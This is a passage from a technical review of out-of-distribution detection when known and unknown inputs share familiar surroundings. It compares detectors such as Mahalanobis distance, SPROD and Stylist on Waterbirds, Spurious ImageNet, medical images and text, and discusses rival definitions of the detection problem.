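| Reweighting | Background labels, or a substitute such as the image border | Each class appears on each background | A few rare photographs dominate the loss |
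| Joint independence penalty | The same | The critic can find background information that remains | The penalty removes useful information or makes training unstable |
| ASCOOD | None beyond images and class labels, though Regmi starts from a pretrained network for birds and faces | The largest gradients lie on the object | It damages the background and keeps the object |
| SPROD | A pretrained network | Misclassified training photographs reveal rare groups | Mistakes have another cause, or there are none |
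| Maximum Concept Matching | Class names and a model trained on captioned images | The model connects the names with the right objects | The names are ambiguous or unfamiliar |

The hardest test of these assumptions is a perfect correlation, in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. None of the experiments above includes this case, but the formulas show what would happen.

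Reweighting is already fragile just below $r$ = 1. At $r$ = 0.99, the example training set would contain only two waterbirds on land. Each would have a weight of 79, and together they would account for 16% of the weighted data. At $r$ = 1, there are no waterbirds on land. Every waterbird gets a weight of 0.2 and every landbird 0.8, so water still predicts the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues' guarantee no longer helps either, because it covers only distributions with the same possible pairings as the training data.

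The independence penalty stops working for a different reason. When the label determines the background, a critic that receives the label can predict the background perfectly, whatever the features contain. The penalty is then constant, so it has no effect on training. Withholding the label from the critic would be worse, because the network could satisfy the penalty only by discarding the information that distinguishes the birds.

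ASCOOD doesn't need rare pairings, such as waterbirds on land, to generate its outliers. But if the training set has no such images, the classification loss doesn't discourage the network from using water to identify waterbirds, and the largest gradients could be in the water pixels.

SPROD would probably find no misclassified photographs in this case and would keep one prototype per class. In the two-feature example, the waterbird prototype would be (1, 1.5), and an empty lake would be at a distance of 1 from it. The training birds would all be at distance 0 from their prototypes, so the detector could reject the lake. But a waterbird photographed on land would be at a distance of 2 from the nearest prototype, so any threshold that rejected the lake would also reject this bird.

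## Evidence from natural photographs, medical images and text

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set the link between object and surroundings themselves, by pasting birds onto backgrounds or choosing which celebrity photographs to keep. Such experiments can show that familiar surroundings cause errors, but not how often this happens in data that hasn't been arranged this way.

### Unknown inputs in the usual setting

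Zhang and Ranganath argue that the problem matters in practice because anomalies and in-distribution inputs tend to be captured in the same settings. This argument requires that unknown inputs often appear in familiar surroundings, and that detectors do worse on them when they do. The first condition is plausible wherever the camera stays in one place, such as above a conveyor belt or in a hospital's scanning room, but testing how often this happens would require records from deployed systems. The studies below measure how detectors perform on images that researchers collected, so they provide evidence only about the second condition.

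Yang, Yu and Desell offer a proof that the risk of unknown inputs overlapping with known ones is unavoidable. If a training set is a finite random sample, the next input always has some probability of having a label that is missing from the set. The theorem doesn't give the size of that probability, which is about 0.1% with two equally common labels and ten training examples. It also concerns missing labels, not whether known and unknown inputs share the same surroundings. Their informal argument is more persuasive. A dataset of diseases collected today can't contain future diseases, however large it is, and those diseases will appear in the same kinds of scan. They accept that some datasets don't have this problem, such as one of Second World War aircraft.

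The factory line, the usual example of a shared setting, may be one of the easier cases. *MIAD* (2023) introduces a dataset for outdoor maintenance inspection. It describes the images in MVTec AD, a standard factory dataset, as taken indoors under controlled conditions. Products of the same kind are roughly aligned pixel by pixel on a clean background. PatchCore, an anomaly detector, reaches an AUROC above 99% on MVTec AD, but it and other methods do significantly worse on the outdoor images. A background that never changes adds about the same amount to every image's score, so it can't hide a defect the way Ren and colleagues' variable backgrounds hid new objects.

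Classifier-based detectors do much worse on the same factory images. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained one classifier to sort metal nuts into sound, bent, flipped and scratched, and another to sort pills into five similar classes. The OOD inputs were nuts and pills with ink on them, a defect absent from the training images. The table gives AUROC, split by whether the ink was similar in colour to the part of the image that the classifier needs for its task.

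| Detector | Pills, similar ink | Pills, other ink | Nuts, similar ink | Nuts, other ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.46% | 78.33% | 58.75% | 45.34% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.86% | 68.72% | 69.77% | 58.30% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.33% | 86.15% | 71.02% | 36.93% |

These results don't contradict PatchCore's. PatchCore learns what defect-free products look like and flags any departure from that. The classifiers learned several defects as known classes, so a detector had to identify ink as a new defect, and detecting damage alone wasn't enough. The features also came from networks trained to separate four or five classes, and those features may not encode ink at all.

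The AUROCs are imprecise because only 16 nuts and 18 pills have ink. A single nut can change an AUROC by six points or more, and averaging over 25 training runs doesn't help because every run uses the same test images. No experiment places the inked nuts in an unfamiliar setting, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from the shared setting.

### Photographs of a bird feeder without a hummingbird

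In ImageNet, hummingbirds often appear at feeders, a correlation that nobody deliberately created. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a feeder in about 15% of the training images of hummingbirds and part of one in another 15%. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class label on its own, and they searched all 1,000 classes for such features.

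Their search starts from the logit $f_k(x)$ of one class. They multiply each feature in the network's last layer by its weight in that logit, then apply principal component analysis to the weighted features of the class's training images. This splits the logit into a sum,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant},$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. For hummingbirds, one component responds mainly to feeders.

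To find out what a component represents, they start from a plain grey image and alter it to maximize that component's contribution. They do this for 128 components per class and keep the ten whose images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence. A person then looks at each generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The component counts as spurious if all of these show something other than the class object. Checking all the classes took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

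Neuhaus and colleagues then built the Spurious ImageNet dataset from 100 of these features. For each one, they ranked nine million photographs from another collection by the component's contribution and took 75 from near the top. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the feature but not the class, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway.

The test measures how well a classifier's probability for "hummingbird" separates hummingbirds from feeders with no hummingbird. The table gives the average AUROC over the 100 features.

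| Classifier | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial changes | ImageNet | 63.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 80.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 85.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | A larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, then ImageNet | 91.0% |
| ViT-B | The same | 91.7% |

The dataset shows that ordinary photographs can cause this error in strong classifiers. It can't show how common the error is, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected photographs that had already fooled at least two classifiers. The selection may also lower some classifiers' scores more than others'. They ranked the photographs using components of the ResNet-50 in the first row, which has the lowest score. But a second adversarially trained ResNet-50, which wasn't used in the selection, scored only 65.1%, so the selection probably explains little of the first network's low score.

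Pretraining on the larger ImageNet helps, possibly because some of the spurious features are classes there. A network that has learned "bird feeder" as a class has a more accurate label for a feeder than "hummingbird". But classes such as flagpole, where the spurious feature is a US flag, and bookshop, where it is a storefront, remained strongly affected.

The two people who labelled the photographs ruled out only the class in question, and some photographs contain another ImageNet class. For example, the classifiers labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds. That is a classification error on an in-distribution image, and under the label definition a detector would be wrong to reject it. Anyone using Spurious ImageNet to test OOD detection, as Zohrabi and colleagues did for SPROD, first has to check that none of the training classes appears in the test photographs.

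A related limitation is that the score uses only the probability of one class. A classifier that confidently labelled an empty feeder "bee" would get a perfect score on the hummingbird test, but a softmax detector would still accept the photograph. The AUROCs in the table measure how strongly classifiers associate a cue with one class, so they are not detection results in the usual sense.

Neuhaus and colleagues also found that removing the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit reduces the error without retraining. This raised the first classifier's AUROC from 63.0% to 76.3% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The gains for the strongest classifiers were mostly below one point, and the correction applies only to cues already found.

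### Dropping the features that change between environments

Labelled environments can replace the human inspection. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, propose a method called Stylist, which needs an environment label for each training image but no class labels. It starts from the features of a pretrained network. For each feature $i$, it compares the distribution of values in every pair of training environments and averages the distances:

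$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \ne b}\left[W\big(f_i(a),\, f_i(b)\big)\right],$$

where $f_i(a)$ is the distribution of the feature in environment $a$, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's values would have to move to match the other's. Stylist removes the features with the highest scores and passes the rest to an ordinary novelty detector.

Smeu and colleagues tested it on three datasets:

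- **fMoW** contains satellite images of buildings with various functions. The environments are continents, and the test images come from Australia, which is absent from the training data.
- **DomainNet** contains common objects in different visual forms. Training uses clip art, infographics, paintings and photographs, and testing uses sketches and quick drawings.
- **COCOShift** is their own synthetic dataset, with objects pasted onto landscapes. In the version below, 95% is the strength of the link between the known classes and certain landscapes.

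Each cell gives the AUROC with all features, then with the features that Stylist keeps.

| Detector | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 46.9% → 54.3% | 50.4% → 51.4% | 52.6% → 58.4% |
| Local outlier factor | 58.0% → 60.8% | 51.1% → 52.0% | 83.4% → 86.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.0% → 60.3% | 50.6% → 50.8% | 79.8% → 85.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, scaled features | 41.9% → 49.9% | 52.5% → 52.8% | 86.2% → 86.2% |

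The largest gains, of 7.4 and 8.0 points, are for detectors that were worse than chance before the selection and close to chance after it. On DomainNet, no detector in the table does much better than chance before or after the selection. The "after" figures are the best results across different numbers of retained features. Smeu and colleagues report that choosing this number on images from the training environments instead of the test set changes AUROC by less than 1.5 points. This supports the COCOShift results, but most of the DomainNet gains are smaller than 1.5 points. The clearest evidence for Stylist therefore comes from the synthetic dataset.

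Smeu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that Stylist's ranking finds environmental features. They split each COCOShift image into object and landscape, extracted features from both, and combined the features into one list. The top 40% of features in the ranking all came from the landscape.

Stylist assumes that the surroundings change more between environments than the objects do. A correlation weakens that assumption, as a calculation with the hand-coded birds from earlier shows. Shape and background again take the values 1 and −1, and each background is one environment.

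| $r$ | Score for background | Score for shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.6 |

At $r$ = 0.9, most photographs with water show waterbirds, so features that describe the bird change between environments almost as much as features that describe the water. With real, noisy features, Stylist could easily remove some of the bird features. Resampling the images so that each environment has the same mix of classes would prevent this, but it requires class labels. Smeu and colleagues tried it and gained at most 0.87%, presumably because the class mix in their data already varied little between environments.

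Their test also differs from the example of the boat on the lake, because both the known and new classes appear in an environment that the training data lacks, and the detector has to ignore the change. A detector can fail this test by rejecting a familiar building in Australia, whereas it fails on spurious OOD inputs by accepting something new in a familiar place. The natural datasets are also ambiguous. The continent of a satellite image is recorded, but European and Australian buildings themselves differ, so "location" covers more than the surroundings.

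### Rulers, ink and annotations in medical images

Medical images often contain rulers, ink marks and text that have nothing to do with the disease. If these marks are more common with one diagnosis, they are a naturally occurring spurious feature, equivalent to the water behind waterbirds.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, sorted two public datasets by hand into images with and without marks (rulers or annotations). They trained classifiers on the unmarked images and treated the marked ones as OOD. The skin dataset had 1,403 images without a ruler and 250 with one. The breast ultrasound dataset had 552 images without annotations and 228 with them. They also made a copy of each of the 478 marked images, covering the mark with pixels from elsewhere in the same image.

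These copies give unusually direct evidence of how an irrelevant feature affects a classifier, because the rest of the image stays almost the same. Removing a ruler sometimes changed the diagnosis, and some marks raised the classifier's confidence to a level similar to its confidence on ordinary images. In each cell below, the first number is the AUROC for detecting marked images and the second is the AUROC for detecting wrong diagnoses, both for a ResNet-18.

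| Detector | Skin images with rulers | Ultrasound images with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 49.3% / 64.0% | 55.8% / 66.3% |
| Energy | 48.5% / 63.6% | 57.6% / 69.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9% / 62.1% | 77.1% / 52.7% |
| Gram matrices | 53.6% / 54.8% | 63.6% / 51.4% |

The low first numbers for the output-based scores, which Anthony and Kamnitsas regard as a failure, are not a failure under the label definition, because a mole next to a ruler is still a mole and the classifier's labels still apply. Judging by the second numbers, the softmax score seems to do better at finding wrong diagnoses, but this result is ambiguous. After Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded low-confidence predictions, a larger share of the remaining OOD predictions were correct only because of the mark. Those diagnoses count as successes only as long as the link between marks and diseases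 stays the same.

The choice of network layer also affects detection. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), Anthony and Kamnitsas added grey squares covering 5 to 10% of a chest X-ray. Mahalanobis distance detected larger squares more easily, and it detected the squares better when computed from earlier layers. These layers may do less well with an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise ordinary scan.

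Anthony and colleagues (2026) compared 40 detectors on marks of different colours. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on images without ink or colour charts. For Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The average difference between similar and dissimilar colours was 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for those using the last layers. Recolouring the charts in the same photographs produced a similar pattern, so other differences between the photographs are unlikely to be the cause.

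This is surprising if one expects inputs that differ more from the training data to be easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues attribute it to the directions in which the training features already vary a lot. Colour changes tend to fall along these directions, to which Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. For example, a shift of 3 in a feature with a standard deviation of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance, while a shift of 1.5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 9. A large change in colour can therefore add less to the distance than a small change in something else. They used images of charts to choose the five directions most sensitive to colour, and removing these directions reduced the difference for ink.

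In another experiment, the classifier had to use the heart, which is normally bright in chest X-rays. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.31% in AUROC. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the heart in all the images and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.28%. How well a detector works on an input therefore depends partly on what the classifier was trained to recognize, as one would expect if training removes other information from the features.

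In all of these experiments, a familiar class appears with an artefact that the classifier has never seen, like a waterbird with a boat beside it. None of them tests a shared mark, where a new class appears with an artefact from the training data. The researchers removed marked images from the training data to avoid a correlation between marks and diagnoses. To test the missing case, a researcher could keep the images with rulers, train on a set where rulers appear mostly with one diagnosis, and then show the classifier a new skin disease with and without a ruler. The existing hand-made labels could be used to build that training set, but a dermatologist would have to confirm that the new disease falls outside the training classes.

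### Scans and slides from the same source

Large medical benchmarks mostly change the source of the images along with their content. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tests 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans. For the brain scans, the test images come from a different scanner, another type of scan or another dataset. This design is useful for showing the paper's main finding, that the best detectors for everyday photographs are likely to do worse on medical images. But a detector can recognise many of these images by their source.

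Tissue slides allow a more direct comparison. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) uses two lung cancers from the CPTAC collection as ID data. Its OOD sets include pancreatic cancer from CPTAC and from another collection, TCGA. These two sets show the same organ, but slides within a collection may share staining and scanning procedures, so the CPTAC set is closer to spurious OOD. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

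| Detector | Pancreas, same collection | Pancreas, other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.89% / 78.96% | 80.66% / 79.43% |
| Energy | 80.35% / 78.42% | 80.40% / 80.86% |
| ODIN | 78.07% / 73.92% | 72.28% / 84.69% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.08% / 51.08% | 95.28% / 33.01% |

The collection barely affects the softmax and energy scores, but Mahalanobis distance accepts 51% of the slides from the familiar collection and 33% from the unfamiliar one. Ming and colleagues found a much larger gap of the same kind on Waterbirds.

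The other sets weaken this interpretation. Mahalanobis distance accepts only 33% of brain tumour slides from the familiar collection, perhaps because brain tissue looks so unlike lung tissue. Its average FPR95 is nearly the same for the two OOD sets from CPTAC (42%) and the four from elsewhere (39%). Unlike these averages, the pancreatic comparison controls for the organ, but it is a single pair, and the two groups of patients may differ in other ways. Sharing a collection is also only a rough substitute for the features that matter, so it would be better to record each slide's scanner and staining method.

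### Topic and style in text

In text, the surroundings can be a passage's style, source or subject when these don't determine the label. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides OOD text into background shift and semantic shift. Restaurant reviews are an example of background shift for a classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, while semantic shift occurs when a news-topic classifier receives an article on a topic absent from its training data.

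"Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them" compared detection scores based on a classifier's confidence with those based on the text's likelihood under a language model, across 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was consistently better at detecting background shift, and confidence was better at detecting semantic shift. A benchmark made mostly of one kind of shift would therefore favour one kind of detector. Both approaches generally failed to detect examples from challenge sets, which researchers write to expose a model's weaknesses.

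Under the label definition, restaurant reviews aren't OOD for a sentiment classifier, because "positive" and "negative" still apply. The tests for semantic shift are closer to the example of the boat on the lake, since the new topics come from the same collection as the familiar ones and presumably share much of their style. Likelihood performs poorly in these tests, similar to what Ren and colleagues found with images and DNA.

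But this comparison doesn't vary the correlation between style and label, so it can't show whether a misleading correlation makes detection worse. The division into background and semantics also comes from the choice of datasets. Holding out a news topic changes the vocabulary and may also change the style, since sports and political reports differ in more than their subject. A stronger test could take articles from two publishers, vary how often each covers each training topic, and then present a new topic from both. The publisher is usually recorded, so nobody would need to judge which words are environmental.

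### Vision-language models

Maximum Concept Matching has high published AUROCs on Waterbirds, but these may not show that models trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, have largely solved the problem of spurious inputs. Zohrabi and colleagues argue in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that such zero-shot tests don't fully capture the problem, because they involve no training data with a spurious correlation.

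In a zero-shot test, the detector receives the words "waterbird" and "landbird" and a test photograph. It never uses the 4,795 training images, so changing $r$ in those images from 0.5 to 0.9 does not change the score of any test photograph, and a flat curve across $r$ would not be evidence of robustness. Only correlations in the pretraining data can affect the score, and captions that mention ducks probably often accompany pictures of water there. Nobody has set the strength of those correlations, and for most models nobody outside the developer can measure it.

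One way to use the training data again is to fit a detector to its features from a vision-language model. Smeu and colleagues did this with nearest neighbours, using all the features.

| Pretrained network | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.0% | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| CLIP | 54.3% | 60.8% | 94.5% |
| ALIGN | 54.6% | 60.6% | 89.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 58.6% | 65.1% | 96.7% |

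The vision-language features are much better on COCOShift, which pastes objects onto landscapes and is the dataset most like Waterbirds, but no better on satellite images. Stylist adds at most 0.4 points to them on COCOShift, compared with 5.3 for the ResNet-18, so even a strong correlation in the training images leaves little room for improvement with these features. But the test landscapes are new, so the result doesn't show how the detector would treat a new object in a landscape from the training set.

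Two ImageNet classifiers were pretrained on captioned images and then trained further on the classification task. On Spurious ImageNet, they had AUROCs of 87.9% and 91.2%. The ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet reached 91.7%, so learning from captions gave no clear advantage over learning from more labels.

Detection can also be poor without any known correlation. In the tests by Yang, Yu and Desell on held-out car models and dishes, CLIPN, a version of CLIP, still accepted 56.6% of the cars and 53.9% of the dishes at the 95% threshold, even with its best score. Its three scores gave AUROCs of 65.0%, 76.5% and 81.1% on the same cars, so the choice of score also mattered. The held-out cars presumably appear on the same sorts of street as the others, but they also have similar bodies, wheels and windows. Without labels for the surroundings, it is impossible to tell which of these similarities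 causes the errors.

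## Rival definitions of the detection problem

Most of the tests described so far apply the label definition, under which a detector should reject an input whose true class is new. Researchers who find this definition too narrow or too hard to apply have proposed several others. Some of these also require a detector to reject certain waterbirds, and one replaces the binary split between ID and OOD with a scale.

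### New classes with a familiar appearance

*ImageNet-OOD*, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, keeps the label definition and calls it new-class detection. It is meant to measure whether detectors respond to new classes or to changes in appearance. The ID data are the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The OOD images come from the larger ImageNet, which was collected the same way, so the two sets should match in source and style.

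A new label doesn't guarantee a new object, however, so the researchers removed several kinds of class from the larger collection:

- classes above or below a known class in the label hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream"
- everything listed under "organism", because the hierarchy misses relationships such as cattle being herbivores
- classes that a network could reasonably place in a broader version of a known class, as a classifier of dogs and vehicles might do with a cat
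- classes that people can't tell apart from known ones in a photograph, such as violas and violins

The final classes took 20 hours to choose by hand and the images another six to check, which left 31,807 images from 637 classes. This selection avoids ambiguous cases such as a beagle shown to a network that has learned only "dog". But the dataset has no animals or plants, so it can't test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar species.

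The table gives AUROC, averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O is another set of photographs of new classes, from a source outside ImageNet. In the last column, the ID inputs are sketches of known classes, which a detector should accept.

| Detector | ID photographs against ImageNet-OOD | ID photographs against OpenImage-O | ID sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 84.6% | 46.4% |
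| Energy | 79.9% | 87.6% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 88.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 76.0% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 76.0% | 26.3% |

ViM beats the softmax score by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but has no advantage on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of nine detectors reaches only 80.7%. Some of the apparent progress in detecting new classes may therefore come from detecting a new source of photographs. The two OOD sets also contain different classes, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

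Every detector in the last column does worse than chance. A photograph of a new object usually scores higher than a sketch of a known one, and the researchers conclude that detectors respond more to appearance than to class. But networks often mislabel sketches, and a low score for a mislabelled sketch is useful. When the researchers counted misclassified sketches as inputs to reject, the softmax score's AUROC rose to 76.8%, while the nearest-neighbour score stayed below chance at 47.2%. Their conclusion is more convincing for feature distances than for the softmax score.

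Two further checks separate the effect of an image's appearance from that of classification errors. The first used only one image, a photograph of an ostrich. When the researchers zoomed in on it, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images that the photograph outscored fell from over 99% to 61.6% with ViM and 83.7% with energy.

The second check used networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about which inputs are familiar. The detectors still tended to reject blurred photographs and accept noisy ones. On ImageNet-OOD they performed at about chance, as expected if its images match the ID photographs in their basic statistics.

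The matching in ImageNet-OOD doesn't cover image backgrounds. Nobody recorded them, so a researcher can't compare a new object in a setting linked to a known class with the same object in other settings.

### Known classes in new settings

The usual tests don't penalize a detector for rejecting waterbirds in unfamiliar settings. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count such rejections as errors. They point out that existing benchmarks either leave out images of known classes whose appearance has changed or treat them as OOD, although classifiers are trained mainly to work beyond their training data.

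Full-spectrum detection therefore adds covariate-shifted ID images to the test. The three original benchmarks have four groups each.

| Group | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays from one source |
| Covariate-shifted ID | House numbers, digits from another collection | The same classes from ImageNet, corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Chest X-rays from two other sources |
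| Near-OOD | Letters, clothes | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Bone X-rays, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Textures, objects, scenes | Digits, clothes, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 images | Digits, objects, textures |

House numbers are OOD for a bird classifier, but for a digit classifier they are known classes in a new style. An energy detector failed badly on DIGITS, accepting the OOD groups along with the ID groups.

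Yang and colleagues propose a score, SEM, that tries to cancel the style:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

Here $x$ stands for the network's final features and $x_n$ for the mean and standard deviation of each channel in its first layer. These statistics mostly reflect colour and texture. The formula has the same form as Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio, and a link between class and background can undermine it in the same way.

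Later results show that full-spectrum detection is hard. In the ImageNet comparison of *OpenOOD v1.5*, MOS, which groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy, lost the least from the change to full-spectrum testing, but its AUROC still fell from 72.85% to 66.17%. Artificially varying the training images helped with near-OOD inputs but had no clear benefit for far-OOD inputs. In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report near-OOD improvements of 15.26% and 18.88% over existing methods on two full-spectrum benchmarks.

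None of these figures measures how a familiar background affects detection. The letters and clothes in DIGITS share a background style with the training digits, but that style isn't linked to any particular digit. COVID leaves out the obvious case, chest X-rays from the training hospital that show a different lung disease.

### Rejecting what the model gets wrong

Full-spectrum detection requires accepting a waterbird in a studio even if the classifier calls it a landbird. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), argue that the decision should depend on the classifier. Their target for an input $x$ with true label $y$ is

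$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y,\\ -1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \ne y,\end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the label that the deployed classifier chooses. Every input from a new class is a rejection, because none of the available labels can be correct. Known classes may fall on either side, whether their appearance is familiar or not.

They support this with a comparison of two classifiers on ImageNet-R, which shows known ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the images correctly, and a CLIP version of it 60.6%. Accepting every image would therefore let through many errors, but rejecting every image would discard many correct labels. A softmax detector meant to reject all the images failed to reject 71.6% of them with the first classifier and 92.3% with the second. When a classifier is more accurate on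 a new style, there is less reason to reject the images, and rejecting them is harder.

Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird in a bamboo forest and the classifier answers "landbird". The label definition counts this as a classification error on an ID input, which the detector should have accepted. Under model-specific detection, the detector should have rejected it. If someone retrains the classifier to rely less on backgrounds and it now answers "waterbird", the detector should accept the same photograph under the model-specific definition too.

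The waterbird can also go undetected for the same reason as the boat. In the Gaussian model from the proof, with $\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 1, a typical waterbird in a setting with $p^{\top}z_e$ = −3 gets a probability of 0.98 for "landbird". A softmax detector would probably accept it, so a misleading background can cause confident errors on known classes as well as new ones.

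Averly and Chao also change the threshold, setting it to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs instead of 95% of all ID inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 birds right and the ten mistakes have the lowest scores. The usual threshold accepts 95 birds, including five of the mistakes. The new one needs to accept only 86 of the correctly classified birds, so it can be higher and reject all ten mistakes. In Averly and Chao's experiments, every detector they tested also accepted a smaller share of new-class inputs at this higher threshold.

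The choice of definition can reverse a ranking of detectors. In *ImageNet-OOD*, the largest logit's AUROC is 0.7 points higher than the softmax score's for new-class detection but 2.8 points lower for failure detection. The two scores rank the new classes almost identically, but the largest logit ranks misclassified ID images higher. This helps if a detector should accept all ID images and hurts if it should reject misclassified ones. Averly and Chao likewise found that the softmax score was generally best at finding errors on known classes, but no single detector was best for new classes.

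Guérin and colleagues (2023) make a similar proposal, out-of-model-scope detection, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and don't show which detector is best at catching errors.

Model-specific detection makes differently trained classifiers harder to compare, because each makes different mistakes and so has a different set of inputs to reject. It also counts a correct label as a success even if the classifier inferred it from water in the background. On the original Waterbirds data, a classifier that used only the background would label 95% of ID photographs correctly, and the definition would require accepting them all.

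### Rejecting inputs without support

The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that testing detectors on new classes understates their value, and that they are best used to warn of subtle changes that reduce a network's accuracy without changing the class. Its argument is that detectors measure how much support an input has in the training distribution, and that a network can't predict reliably without such support. In a case study on outlining polyps in colon images, using detectors this way cut the expected lifetime cost per patient by more than 40%.

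A prediction is unreliable when the training data doesn't support it, but it can still be correct. If a classifier recognises a waterbird in a studio, rejecting the photograph makes a person check a correct answer. Whether this objection matters depends on how often the model is right about unfamiliar inputs and on the consequences of accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) give costs for their polyp study. A correct detection costs $635 and a missed polyp $6,735. Calling in a clinician costs $1,905 if the model would have been wrong and $1,955 if it would have been right. They present these costs mainly as an illustration. The table combines the costs with the model's accuracy on four sets of images.

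| Images | Model's accuracy | Cost with no detector | Cost if the detector flags every image | Cost if it flags only the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 87% | $1,428 | $1,949 | $800 |
| EndoCV2020 | 74% | $2,221 | $1,942 | $965 |
| CVC-ClinicDB | 71% | $2,404 | $1,941 | $1,003 |
| Etis-Larib | 33% | $4,722 | $1,922 | $1,486 |

For EndoCV2020, flagging every image saves money because a missed polyp is expensive, even though the model would have classified about three quarters of the images correctly. With these costs, flagging a whole set saves money whenever the model's accuracy on it is below about 79%. The objection is therefore weak for all three unfamiliar sources. It would be strong for a new source on which the model was 95% accurate, where flagging everything would double the cost. The last column has the lowest cost in every row, but it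 requires a perfect error detector.

Detectors can also estimate how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. If a detector flags a share $t$ of all inputs, correctly flags a share TPR of the unfamiliar ones and correctly accepts a share TNR of the familiar ones, then the share of unfamiliar inputs is

$$p = \frac{t - (1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}.$$

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that this estimate is less accurate when the detector's success varies between kinds of OOD data. The Waterbirds results suggest how large the error could be. At $r$ = 0.7, Ming and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector rejected 99.2% of non-spurious inputs and about 31% of spurious ones. Suppose an operator measures TPR on non-spurious inputs and then runs the detector on a stream in which 20% of the inputs are spurious. The detector flags about 10% of the stream, including false alarms, and the formula puts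 the share of unfamiliar inputs at 5.4% instead of 20%.

### Degrees of shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, think nobody can say exactly how different an input must be before it becomes OOD. They compare the question to the ancient puzzle of how many grains one must remove before a heap of sand stops being a heap. They propose to measure the amount of shift instead.

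Their measure starts from the features that CLIP computes for an image. A matrix $W$ rotates these features, and the result is split into a semantic first half and a covariate second half. The researchers find $W$ using short texts, since the subject or style of a text is easy to change. For example, "a photo of a boat" can be changed to "a photo of a violin" or "a sketch of a boat". Training moves the violin text away from the original in the semantic part while keeping the sketch text close, and does the reverse in the covariate part. Because CLIP places images and matching texts near each other, the same rotation should work for images.

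The semantic shift of a test image is then its distance to the nearest ID image in the semantic part:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ID}} \text{dist}(x_{\text{sem}},\, x'_{\text{sem}}).$$

The covariate shift $D_{\text{cov}}$ uses the other part in the same way. In practice, they use the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. They divide each shift into eight levels and sort 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet into the resulting 64 groups.

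The separation is good but incomplete. Accuracy on ImageNet classes was 67.5% with the semantic part alone, close to the 70.1% with the full features. With the covariate part alone, accuracy was 7.3%, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

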